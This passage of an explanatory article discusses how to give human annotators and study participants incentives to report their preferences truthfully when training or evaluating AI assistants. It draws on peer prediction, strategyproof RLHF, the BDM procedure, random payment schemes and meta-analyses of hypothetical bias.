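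The researchers then looked at the seven remaining pairs and counted how often people chose the response that the dataset listed as preferred:

| Type of golden question | Passed both | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated the two groups better, by 11 percentage points against 7. This 4-point difference is weak evidence because it amounts to less than a third of one item per person. The instructed questions also had a flaw. The task was to pick the safer response, but in one published version the added line directed people to a reply with tips for making an ex feel bad on social media, so a careful reader who stuck to the task would have failed.

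Everyone in the experiment could earn the bonus, so the results show how well golden questions identify careful annotators, but not whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

A bigger problem is that items with certain answers reveal little about matters on which people differ. The researchers' examples of pairs with no certain answer are two decent histories of the bed and two sensible lists of advice about devices for elderly people. Labels on pairs like these would tell a developer something about taste. But an annotator who understands the system can work out that a pair with no obvious answer is not a test, and stop trying on those pairs. Choosing golden questions with more certain answers also makes them less like the ordinary items they are supposed to resemble. And if a reward model selects the golden questions, the company is paying annotators to agree with what that model already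 predicts.

### Paying for answers nobody can check

Another family of methods scores people's answers against each other. Paying only for agreement would reward Ruth for choosing the reply she expects most people to choose. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed peer prediction, which pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's. In a later version, described in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025), Ruth gains when she and another person agree on the same question and loses when her answer to one question matches the other person's answer to a different one. Always giving the popular answer then earns nothing on average. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) introduced a method that asks people for their own answer and for a guess at how everyone else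 will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% choose the blunt reply when the average guess was 20%, they score well despite being a minority. This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so each expects their own answer to be more common than others predict.

Paying people by their truth serum scores has made their answers more truthful in at least one setting. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, participants said which items they recognised from a set of brand names and scientific terms, a third of which were made up. But the theory behind these methods assumes that everyone else answers honestly and, in its standard form, that people start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which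 applies peer prediction to language models, calls the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic and proves that a large and diverse pool can replace it.

The form of payment can also affect whether annotators answer honestly. Zhang and colleagues point out that honesty gives the highest average score, but that a bonus for scoring above a cutoff can make a gamble more attractive. Under one of the methods, always giving the rarest answer lowers a person's average score but improves their chance of a top score. A company therefore can't safely combine peer prediction with the usual cutoff.

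### When people know they are training an AI

So far Ruth has had no interest in what the company does with her labels. Someone who will use the resulting model, or who has strong views on how it should behave, cares a great deal. For that person, labels have real consequences, which may be a reason to answer untruthfully. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours.

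Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, measured a milder form of this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. Another 103 played without this information. Everyone responded to 24 offers ranging from $1 to $6 and received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

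In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found that the people training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $3 or less, and treated the fair ones no differently. The extra rejections cost them at most 15 cents each. In a second experiment, people did the same even when only others would encounter the AI. Participants also kept rejecting more when they played again and knew that they were no longer training the AI.

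These rejections needn't be lies, since the participants may sincerely have wanted a fairer AI. But they would mislead a developer trying to learn which offers people normally accept, even though every choice involved real money. The rejections don't seem to be calculated manipulation either. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have earned them more, both immediately and later. Theories that assume annotators work out their best lie may therefore predict behaviour badly, though they show which rules a determined person could exploit.

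### Why a median is harder to manipulate than an average

Suppose three people tell a developer how warm an assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 2, 4 and 9, and the developer uses the average, 5. If the third person reports 10 instead of 9, the average rises to 5.33, which is closer to what she wants.

The first person can respond the same way by reporting 0. If everyone keeps adjusting, they end up reporting 0, 2 and 10. The average is 4, a reasonable compromise, but the developer has a false record of what each person wants.

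If the developer uses the median, the result is 4 from the start. The third person can't raise it by reporting a higher number, and reporting less than 4 would move it further from 9. Likewise, the first person can't lower it by reporting a lower number, and the second already has the result he wants. A rule is strategyproof when nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Annotators can exaggerate their preferences in pairwise labels, even though they can't write down a 10. Someone who would honestly choose warm replies 73% of the time can click on them 95% of the time, which raises the warm replies' lead in the Bradley-Terry model from one point to 2.9. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), when annotators differ in ways the data doesn't record, standard training amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns points for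 every rival it beats. Under that rule, voters can help their favourite by marking down its strongest rival.

### What truthful labels cost

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether training can be made strategyproof. They define training as strategyproof if an annotator can never get a model that better fits her true preferences, on average, by labelling according to false ones, whatever labels the other annotators give.

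They show that existing methods for combining different people's preferences fail this test. In one of their examples, adapted here to AI replies, Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about warmth. Assistant A scores 0.5 on both, while assistant B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. A's total is 1 and B's is 0.75, so A wins if both people report honestly. But if Ana pretends to dislike warmth as much as Ben likes it, their opinions on warmth cancel out, so brevity decides the choice and Ana gets B, which she prefers.

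In the worst case, one strategic annotator can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating her views on a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

Preventing this completely can be just as harmful. The researchers prove that with *k* annotators, any strategyproof method must sometimes deliver only 1/*k* of the best achievable total satisfaction. The proof uses the classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. If the rule follows one of ten annotators and the other nine want the opposite, those nine lose. This is a worst case, and groups whose members mostly agree would lose much less.

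Their remedy is a version of the median. The developer estimates separately how much each annotator values each feature of a response, and how uncertain each estimate is, then takes the median for each feature. To limit the damage from poorly estimated preferences, the developer scores each candidate model using the medians least favourable to it that the data allow, and picks the model with the highest score.

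The method avoids the impossibility result only by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature independently. That assumption fails for Ana and Ben, who have only two assistants to choose from. When it holds, the method is approximately strategyproof, and the limit on what anyone can gain by lying halves when each annotator provides four times as many labels.

The loss in model quality has two parts. Using a median instead of an average causes a loss that shrinks as more people take part. Estimating everyone's preferences separately adds a second loss, which grows with the number of people. To keep the second loss constant while doubling the number of annotators, a developer would need four times as many labels from each of them, or eight times as many in total.

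The first part shrinks only if the median approaches the average as the group grows, and lopsided preferences prevent this. Suppose two-thirds of people mildly dislike warmth, at −1, and a third strongly want it, at +5. The average is +1 and the median is −1, however many people the developer asks. Exaggeration has little effect on the median because the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect that a third of these people really do care five times as much.

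Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, accept the same sacrifice more openly. They leave aside the problem of estimating preferences from noisy labels and prove that two simple rules are strategyproof, so nobody gains by exaggerating. The first rule holds a separate vote on every question the model will face and counts only which answer each person prefers, so a dangerous medical error gets no more weight than a clumsy phrase. The second picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences on every question.

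A stake therefore makes answers more truthful only if the rule for using those answers makes the truth a person's best answer. Ruth can only get the wrong assistant by lying when her choice decides which one does her own tax form. But if her click is averaged with other people's to set how an assistant behaves for everyone, caring about the result gives her a reason to exaggerate, and she might have answered more honestly with nothing at stake.

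## Designing a choice that counts

Ruth has no reason to lie when she picks the assistant that will do her own tax form. To set up a choice like this, a researcher has to decide what Ruth can win or lose, which rule turns her answer into an outcome, and how many of her answers to carry out. The researcher also has to check that she understands the rule, which is harder than it sounds.

### What a participant can win or lose

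The easiest prize to arrange is money that depends on how well an AI system performs. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), participants bid to use an AI tool that earned them 50 cents if it drew a diagram correctly, so they had a stake in the result even if they didn't care about diagrams. But as with Ruth's tax task, the bids mostly reflect how well people expect the tool to perform.

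To learn what people want, researchers have to offer something participants might want anyway, which restricts who can take part. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, compared ways of searching for concerts, plays and sports events in New York City. The prize was a ticket to the event the participant had picked. They therefore recruited only residents of New York and New Jersey, and included only events with tickets under $200. They also needed a recruitment platform that let them send tickets, since many platforms allow only monetary rewards.

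A bonus can spoil a study by rewarding the behaviour the researcher wants to measure. *Incentive-Tuning* discusses an experiment on how far people rely on AI advice when planning trips. One option was to pay participants extra for correct answers when the AI was wrong. The researchers decided not to recommend this because people would then have checked the AI's advice to earn the bonus, and the experiment was meant to measure how much they check it without being paid extra to do so.

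Real losses are harder to arrange, because few people would sign up for a study that might cost them money. Researchers usually give participants an allowance and let them lose part of it, although people may spend money they have just been given more freely than their own.

### Binding choices

In a binding choice, a participant picks one of two assistants and gets the one she picked. The rule needs almost no explanation, and a mistake loses her the full difference in value between the two. For example, if the blunt assistant is worth $1 more to her than the agreeable one, picking the agreeable one costs her $1.

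Ruth's choice still shows only which assistant she prefers, but the researcher can find out how strong the preference is by adding money to one option. If she still picks the blunt assistant over the agreeable one plus $1, the blunt one is worth at least $1 more to her.

Ruth can also delegate the decision to an AI agent by describing her wishes in writing, as participants did in the lottery experiment. But a bad result is hard to interpret, because the agent may have misread a good description. It helps if Ruth makes some of the same choices herself, so that the researcher can compare them with the agent's.

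### Naming a price

The BDM procedure measures how much Ruth values the assistant. She states the most she would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys at that price. Otherwise she keeps her money.

Suppose the assistant is worth $4 to her and the price is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $10. If she bids $6 instead of $4, the outcome changes only when the price is between $4 and $6, and then she pays more than the assistant is worth to her. Below $4 she buys with either bid, and above $6 she buys with neither. If she bids $2, she misses the chance to buy at prices between $2 and $4, which are less than the assistant is worth to her. Whatever the price turns out to be, no other bid does better than $4.

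With the truthful bid she buys 40% of the time, at an average price of $2, so her expected gain is 40% of $2, or $0.80. With a bid of $6 she buys 60% of the time at an average price of $3, for an expected gain of $0.60. In general, if the assistant is worth *v* dollars to her and she bids *b*, then

$$\text{expected gain} = \int_0^b \frac{v-p}{10}\,dp = \frac{v^2-(v-b)^2}{20}$$

The gain is largest when *b* equals *v*, and a bid that is wrong by *e* dollars costs her *e*²/20 on average.

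### A penalty of five cents

By this formula, a bid that is wrong by $1 costs Ruth 5 cents on average. If the researcher carries out the bids of only one participant in twenty, the same error costs her a quarter of a cent. The BDM procedure removes her reasons to lie, but she gains almost nothing by working out whether the assistant is worth $4 or $5 to her.

A narrower range of prices makes errors more expensive. With prices from $0 to $5, the same $1 error costs 10 cents. But then the researcher can't measure values above $5, and people may take the range as a hint about what the assistant is worth.

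Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, tested the procedure with cards whose value participants knew. They gave each of 2,575 people online a card worth $1 or $3 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it back. The computer then drew an offer between zero and an upper limit of $4, $5 or $6. If the offer was at least as high as their price, people sold the card for the amount offered. Otherwise, they received the card's value. The best answer was the card's value, but only 15.5% of answers matched it exactly and 31% came within 10% of it.

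The chance of being paid made no detectable difference to the average error. Some people knew that their decisions would count, others had a 50%, 1% or 0.2% chance of being paid, and the rest knew that the money was imaginary. The average error was 51% of the card's value when payment was certain and 55% when the money was imaginary.

This evidence against real stakes is weaker than it seems, because the experiment compared small penalties with smaller ones. Even with certain payment and the narrowest range, asking $1 too much cost at most 12.5 cents on average. The economist Glenn Harrison made a similar point in 1989 about auction experiments, in which bids that looked far from the theoretical optimum cost the bidders very little.

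The errors were also systematic. When the card was worth $2 more, the average asking price rose by only about $1.25. When the highest possible offer rose from $4 to $6, people asked about 42 cents more for the $1 card, although its value hadn't changed. If people bid for AI assistants in the same way, a researcher would probably still learn which one they value more, but would underestimate the difference by more than a third.

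### Bids for an unreliable tool

The diagram study shows how these problems can affect research on AI. Anthis and colleagues had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. Participants then saw new diagrams and bid to have the tool attempt each one, using a prompt they wrote themselves.

The researchers gave everyone the same allowance, whatever errors they had seen, and set the maximum bid below the 50-cent reward. They hid the results until the end so that a lucky first attempt couldn't influence later bids. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

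The order makes sense, but the differences are small. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, and who cared only about average earnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents. The actual drop was 6 cents. Some of this gap may be reasonable, because ten diagrams are not much evidence and a participant's own prompt might fail even if the tool was good. But the bids are also close to 25 cents, the middle of the range, which is where confused bidders tended to end up with the cards.

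The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance, but a survey of how useful people expected AI to be did show an effect. The researchers accept that the bidding method may partly explain why the bids did not. If the prices ran evenly from 0 to 50 cents, a bid that was 2 cents off would have cost a participant about 0.04 cents.

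### Price lists

A price list breaks the BDM procedure into a series of simple choices. Participants in Allu and Kagan's study picked an event and then saw eleven rows, each offering either a ticket or a sum of cash. The cash rose in $5 steps from $0 in the top row to $50 in the bottom row. The researchers drew one row at random for each winner and handed over whatever that person had chosen in it. Someone who chose the ticket over $25 but chose $30 over the ticket therefore valued the ticket at between $25 and $30.

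Answering truthfully is best for much the same reason as before. Ruth's answer in the $25 row matters only if the researcher draws that row, and then she gets what she chose. She also only has to say which of two things she would rather have, so she doesn't need to understand why she should bid her true value.

The designer has to guess in advance how high the list should go. In a pilot with 40 people, fewer than 10% reached the top, so the researchers settled on $50. In the main study, a large share of participants never switched to cash. The researchers recorded their valuations as $52.50 when calculating averages, though some may have valued their ticket at far more.

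The software also filled in the remaining rows as soon as someone answered one. This saved clicking and prevented contradictions, such as taking $20 over the ticket but refusing $30. But these contradictions would have shown the researchers who was confused.

People who could use both filters and an AI chat valued their chosen event at $30.44 on average, compared with $27.93 for those with only filters and $24.97 for those with only the chat. Only the difference between the highest and lowest figures was statistically significant. Allu and Kagan suggest that people with only the chat searched too narrowly, because no menu showed them what was on offer. The three groups ranked in the same order on unpaid satisfaction ratings.

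### Carrying out one choice at random

A researcher who asks Ruth to make twenty choices could carry out all of them, but that is expensive and can change her answers. An example from Ohio State University shows why her answers can change. Someone who would rather have a piece of fruit than a single shoe may still choose the left shoe in one question and the right shoe in the next, because together they make a pair. Similarly, Ruth might prefer the blunt assistant for each task on its own, whether filling in her tax form or checking it, but choose a different assistant for each if both choices will be carried out, so that she gets a second opinion.

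The standard solution is to carry out one of the participant's answers, drawn at random after she has given them all. Because she gets only one of the things she chose, she has no reason to think about how they go together.

Azrieli, Chambers and Healy show in *Incentives in Experiments* that giving participants what they chose in one randomly drawn question makes truthful answers best if their preferences satisfy a condition called monotonicity. Under this condition, if Ruth prefers the blunt assistant to the agreeable one, she also prefers any gamble that might give her the blunt assistant to the same gamble with the agreeable one in its place. Changing a false answer to a true one then improves what she gets if the researcher draws that question, and makes no difference if the researcher draws another. If a researcher assumes only monotonicity, this is essentially the only incentive-compatible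 rule. Giving her what she chose in every question works if her favourites from the separate questions also make the best combination, which is not true in the shoe example.

People's behaviour doesn't always fit monotonicity, even though it sounds hard to dispute. A random draw turns every choice into a gamble, including a choice of something certain. Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, tested whether this changes people's answers. In their experiment, 1,003 people made a series of decisions, knowing that one decision might be drawn for payment. They then answered one of the questions again, and about half of them learned beforehand that this last answer alone would determine their pay.

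The random draw distorted the answers to two of the four decisions the researchers tested. In one pair of questions, people chose between a certain $5 and an 80% chance of $7, and between a 25% chance of $5 and a 20% chance of $7. According to standard economic theory, someone who takes the safer option in one question should take it in the other. Under random payment, 59% of people were consistent. When the researchers replaced the distorted answers with ones that counted for certain, the figure was 69%.

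Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether paying for one randomly selected choice distorts what people choose, and Calford and Chakraborty point out that most of those studies were small. In an experiment with lotteries, Drichoutis and colleagues found no difference between paying for one choice and paying for all of them when one option was a guaranteed sum. When both options were gambles, paying for every choice made people more cautious.

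Choices between AI assistants may be less sensitive than choices between lotteries. A designer can check this with Calford and Chakraborty's method, which adds only one repeated question per person, with different people repeating different questions. Showing each choice on its own screen also helps, because people tend to treat a list of choices as a single decision and take more risks in it.

### Paying one person in twenty

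A researcher can save more money by carrying out choices for only some participants. Allu and Kagan drew one winner from each session of 20. They recruited 389 people, so even if every winner had taken a $200 ticket, the prizes would have cost about $4,000, compared with $78,000 for giving everyone a ticket.

Carrying out all 5,000 choices like Ruth's would cost the researcher $42,500. If 250 people make 20 choices each and the researcher carries out one per person, the cost falls to $2,125. Carrying out one choice for only one person in twenty reduces it to about $106.

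Truthful answers are still best under such a scheme, but mistakes cost less. Suppose someone in the events study took $25 instead of a ticket worth $28 to her. She would lose $3 only if she won the draw and that row came up, a 1 in 220 chance. Her expected loss would be about 1.4 cents.

Paying only some participants seems to affect their answers less than one might fear. Drichoutis and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Ahles and colleagues in which paying 10% or even 1% of participants produced much the same valuations as paying everyone. All of these valuations were lower than those given when the money was imaginary. In the card experiment, by contrast, imaginary money made no difference, perhaps because a card has a fixed value, so people have nothing to exaggerate.

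Very small chances of payment still carry a practical risk that nobody will be paid. Drichoutis and colleagues gave 503 people a 0.2% chance, so they could expect to pay about one. In a study of 100 people with the same chance, probably nobody would be paid.

### When people misread the rules

In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) gave students a card worth $2 and had them name a selling price under the BDM procedure. Only 16.7% named a price within 5 cents of $2. Cason and Plott concluded that some students thought they would receive the price they named, as in an ordinary sale. Asking for more than $2 is sensible for someone who believes this, but their answer doesn't measure what the card is worth to them.

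Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the mistakes. Cason and Plott's explanation, that people confuse the BDM procedure with an auction where the winner pays their own bid, is less certain. When researchers compared people's BDM answers with their bids in a real auction of that kind, the results didn't fit this explanation.

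For a designer, finding out who is confused matters more than finding out why. A designer can't tell this from the bids for an AI assistant, because nobody knows what the right bid is, so the study also needs an item with a known value. In *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014), participants also valued a known sum of money and calculated the payoffs from their choices. The researchers could then check whether their main result held among people who had clearly understood the task, and it did.

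A comprehension quiz is a weaker check. Drichoutis and colleagues asked people questions about the rules, corrected their mistakes and made them enter the right answer before going on. Most participants still bid wrongly. Anthis and colleagues report that nobody described being confused by the bidding, but people who have misunderstood a rule often don't know it.

Changing the rule can help a little. When Drichoutis and colleagues replaced the random price with an auction among four people, 20% of answers were exactly right and 43% were within 10%. But the auction requires four people online at the same time, and software bidders had to fill empty places for about a third of the participants.

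### When the incentives make answers worse

Even people who understand a question can answer it less truthfully once they see how the researcher will pay them. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied a payment rule for questions about probability, such as how likely Ruth thinks an assistant's answer is to be correct.

Their participants knew the chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one. Suppose it was 80%. They then had to report this chance, and their report determined their odds of winning $8:

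| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (true) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |

Reporting the truth gives the best overall chance, but reporting 70% lowers it by only one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. Reporting 70% also looks attractive because it gives up 5 points in one column and gains 15 in the other, and people can easily forget that red is four times as likely as blue.

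People who saw numbers like these gave more false reports than people who didn't, and their reports drifted towards 50%. Another group, who learned the numbers gradually from feedback, reported as accurately as the uninformed group at first and then got worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Danz and colleagues put the error rate with full information at over 40% and found that only 15% of participants consistently told the truth.

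The distortion was large enough to change a scientific conclusion. The researchers repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When they didn't show the numbers, they replicated the original finding that men were more overconfident and that this helped explain the difference. The gap in confidence disappeared when they showed the numbers.

Danz and colleagues propose two checks for an incentive rule. The first is whether explaining the incentives makes people more truthful on a question with a known answer. The second is whether most people pick the best option, according to the theory, when they are shown only the odds and not asked about their beliefs. The rule they studied failed both checks.

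A designer may do better with a simpler question. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several complex payment rules, including a version of the BDM procedure, with simply asking people and paying them nothing for accuracy. The complex rules didn't always produce better data.

### Disbelief and free money

A participant who doubts that the prize will arrive is answering a hypothetical question. Allu and Kagan told participants "This is real!" and asked in a quiz whether the task was hypothetical. The quiz catches people who skipped the instructions, but someone can answer correctly without believing the answer. It would be more informative to ask participants, after they choose, how likely they thought they were to get the prize, especially if the doubters turn out to have bid differently.

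Researchers can also damage each other's credibility, since the same people take part in many online studies. In one of the 97 studies reviewed in *Incentive-Tuning*, researchers promised a $2 bonus to at least the most thorough half of participants, then secretly gave it to everyone. Nobody lost money, but anyone who found out had reason to doubt bonus rules in later studies. Only five of the 97 studies discussed how the researchers had explained payments to participants.

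The trouble with an allowance is that Ruth didn't have the money ten minutes ago. She might happily spend $4 of it on an assistant for which she wouldn't take $2 out of her own purse. Her bid would look perfectly normal, so the researcher has to test for this separately. Drichoutis and colleagues describe an auction experiment in which Ham and colleagues gave randomly chosen bidders extra money and found that it affected their bids. A designer can do the same by giving some people $5 and others $15. If the second group bids more for the same assistant, some of the difference comes from the allowance. (The maximum bid has to be the same for both groups, or it could cause a difference by itself.)

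Having people earn the money first may make them more careful with it. A price list like the one for event tickets avoids the allowance, because people choose between the prize and cash. But giving up $25 they might have won may still hurt less than paying $25. If the researcher only wants to compare two assistants, free money is less of a problem, as long as it raises both bids by about the same amount.

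### Fifteen dollars that nobody could spend

Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, set out to test whether people would pay more for AI-generated text they found beautiful. The 117 participants rated texts by four unnamed models, including an explanation of an economic concept and an email to a manager. They then had a $15 allowance to bid for premium access to their preferred model. Karim correctly explained the BDM procedure to them, with a price drawn uniformly from $0 to $15.

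The bids did not determine what anyone paid or received. Karim concedes that they were "hypothetical or weakly incentivized valuations". The average bid was $6.70, and 12.8% of participants bid nothing. Each extra point on the beauty scale was associated with a bid about 52 cents higher, but this association was not statistically significant.

The effect of the missing payments on the bids depends on whether participants believed the offer. Those who believed it had the same reasons to bid truthfully as if it had been real, but those who realized it was fake were answering a hypothetical question. The bids alone don't show how many people were in each group.

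Karim suggests that the weak incentives may have hidden a real effect of beauty. That's possible, but the study might have missed a modest effect even with stronger incentives, because it was small and bids varied a lot, with a standard deviation of $4.21.

It is also unclear whether the bids were for premium access to a model or for use of the chosen text, since the paper mentions both. These could have very different values, because someone might pay $15 for a month with a good assistant but have no use for an explanation of opportunity cost. Karim would have had to decide which the bids were for before delivering anything.

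Giving the bids real consequences would have been fairly cheap. Drawing one participant in twenty at random would have given about six people $15 each to spend or keep, for a total of about $90 plus the cost of access for those who bought it.

### A checklist

Before recruiting anyone, a designer should be able to answer these questions:

- What exactly does the participant get, for how long, and would the people being recruited have any use for it?
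- Could anyone do better by giving a false answer? Work through an example with numbers, as with the $4 assistant.
- How much does a typical mistake cost the participant, after allowing for the chance that the choice is never carried out?
- Would a binding choice or a price list answer the question just as well as a bid?
- Does the study include at least one item with a known value, and will the results be reported with and without the people who got it wrong?
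- If one choice is drawn at random, does each choice have its own screen, and does one of them come up again when it counts for certain?
- Do people answer the known item better or worse after reading about the incentives?
- Did participants believe that they would be paid, and did the size of the allowance affect their bids?
- Is there money and time set aside to deliver every prize exactly as promised?

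The published report should then give the payment rule and what people received. *Incentive-Tuning* offers a template that covers the purpose of the payments, the base rate and the reasons for it, the bonus rule, and the average and median amounts paid.

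## How far real stakes change answers

Delivering real prizes is worthwhile only if people answer differently when they will receive what they choose. Economists and marketing researchers have been testing this since the 1970s, usually by asking people what they would pay for something and comparing the answers with what people pay when the money is real. The results depend on the product. Hunters valued a hunting permit more highly when the sale was imaginary, while people who imagined buying strawberries valued them about the same as people who could really buy them.

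### From 21% to 200%

Several teams have pooled these experiments. For each comparison, they divide the amount people said they would pay by the amount people paid when the money was real. A ratio of 1 means no hypothetical bias, and a ratio of 2 means the stated amount was twice the real one.

List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, found that hypothetical values were about three times the real ones. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, included only comparisons that used the same procedure for the hypothetical and the real question, and found a median ratio of hypothetical to real values of 1.35. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, excluded public goods such as environmental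 protection and found an average overstatement of 21%. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, included both public and private goods and found that hypothetical values were about twice the real ones.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Comparisons | Average ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | 58 or 174, depending on who counts | about 3 | not given |
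| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 115 | 1.21 | not given |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |

These figures are more consistent than they seem, because a few extreme results pull the averages up. Suppose five studies find ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 8. The median is 1.35 and the average is 2.61, almost exactly what Murphy and colleagues report for their real data, in which the highest ratio was 25. Schmidt and Bijmolt dropped two extreme results and averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which gives large values less weight. Averaging logarithms in the five-study example gives a ratio of 1.81. The two medians in the table are close, so a typical overstatement is probably around 35% to 40%, with a minority of studies far above that.

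Atozou and colleagues also included studies that used special wording or later corrections to reduce the bias. Without those studies, their median rises to 1.58 and their average to 2.52.

### What makes the bias larger

The type of good is a popular explanation for why hypothetical bias varies. People can promise a generous sum for a cleaner lake without having to pay it, and the promise makes them look public-spirited. List and Gallet found a smaller bias for private goods, and this held up when Murphy and colleagues rechecked their data. List and Gallet also found a larger bias when people named the price at which they would sell something, but the recheck showed that this depended on two extreme results from a single study, which had also used different procedures for the real and imagined prices.

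In the larger dataset of Atozou and colleagues, though, the median ratio is 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones. Of the six earlier meta-analyses they list, three found less bias for private goods, one found more, and one found no clear difference.

People may also exaggerate more when the sum is larger. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, people who say they would pay $7.18 would pay $3.89, and people who say $26.55 would pay $10.24, so the ratio of stated to actual payment rises from 1.8 to 2.6. Some of this rise may be a statistical artefact, because answers that happen to be exaggerated are also more likely to be high.

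Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect measures overstate what people will pay by more than direct questions do. In conjoint analysis, the best-known indirect method, people choose repeatedly between products that differ in features and price, and the researcher works out from their choices what each feature is worth to them. For everyday goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt estimate an overstatement of 9% with direct questions and 19% with indirect ones. For specialty goods, which people put a lot of effort into choosing, the figures are 28% and 40%. Marketing textbooks have long recommended indirect methods, and researchers expected them to be more accurate because choosing between products resembles shopping more than naming a price does.

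They suggest that people may make their first choice more or less arbitrarily and then stay consistent with it. People may also compare the prices on the screen with each other instead of asking whether they would pay any of them.

Differences in measurement method may also explain this result. Thirty of the 115 comparisons measured the imagined price indirectly, but only nine measured the real price that way. At least 21 therefore compared an indirect measure, such as a conjoint survey, with a direct one, such as an auction, so the method changed along with the stakes. Murphy and colleagues, who excluded such comparisons, found less bias with choice-based methods, but their category also includes yes-or-no questions about a single price, which Schmidt and Bijmolt count as direct.

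The two teams also disagree about students, who show more bias in one analysis and less in the other. Murphy and colleagues warn that there is no theory of hypothetical bias to guide which factors to include, and that the results change depending on which are chosen.

People sometimes understate how much they value something. In 16 of Schmidt and Bijmolt's 115 comparisons, the imagined price was lower than the real one. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, point out that the direction of the bias varies between fields. In transport research, estimates of the value of saved travel time are usually lower when they come from surveys than when they come from people's real journeys.

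Studies also differ in how real their "real" choices are. Haghani and colleagues found that 39 evaluations of choice experiments took their benchmark from another experiment in which choices had at least some consequences, and only seven used the behaviour of people who didn't know they were being observed. The real price can depend on how the researcher collects it. Schmidt and Bijmolt estimate that hypothetical prices overstate real ones by 33% when participants practised the real bidding procedure first, and by 9% when they didn't. Perhaps people learn through practice to bid less when the money is real.

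### When stakes seem to make no difference

Most of this evidence concerns prices, and stakes seem to matter much less for some other questions. Fitzgerald lists recent studies that found no significant difference between real and imagined stakes in how much risk people take with lotteries, how much they discount future payments, and how well they do on short reasoning tests.

A small study can miss a real difference. One of the lottery studies guarded against this with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. It found that people made practically the same number of safe choices with real and imagined money. Most of the others showed only that they did not detect a difference.

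Older reviews found more effects. Among the studies in a 1999 review, Fitzgerald counts 36 that compared real with imagined stakes. In 26 of them, the stakes changed the typical answer on at least one measure. This standard is generous because a study with several measures has several chances to meet it.

Participants may also think imaginary stakes are real. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) used a game in which one person decides how to split a sum with someone else. When the sum was £5, people kept more of it if the money was real. In a separate study of 299 people, many of those who read the usual instructions for imaginary payments still expected to be paid. The confusion eased only when the instructions said that "unfortunately, the money is not real".

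If many participants mistake imagined stakes for real ones, as Karim's bidders may have done, the measured difference between the two will be too small.

Economists also expect real stakes to make answers less noisy. Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi (2014), in an addendum to Murphy and colleagues' meta-analysis, found that the spread of real answers was on average about two-thirds that of imagined ones. But if everyone overstated by 35%, the spread would also grow by 35%, without anyone becoming more careless. The variation that the original studies' statistical models could not explain is a better measure of carelessness, and its average ratio of real to imagined was 0.90. In the game with £1 or £5, the imagined answers were less spread out than the real ones, because people clustered around the respectable answer of an equal split.

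### Unpaid ratings against paid bids

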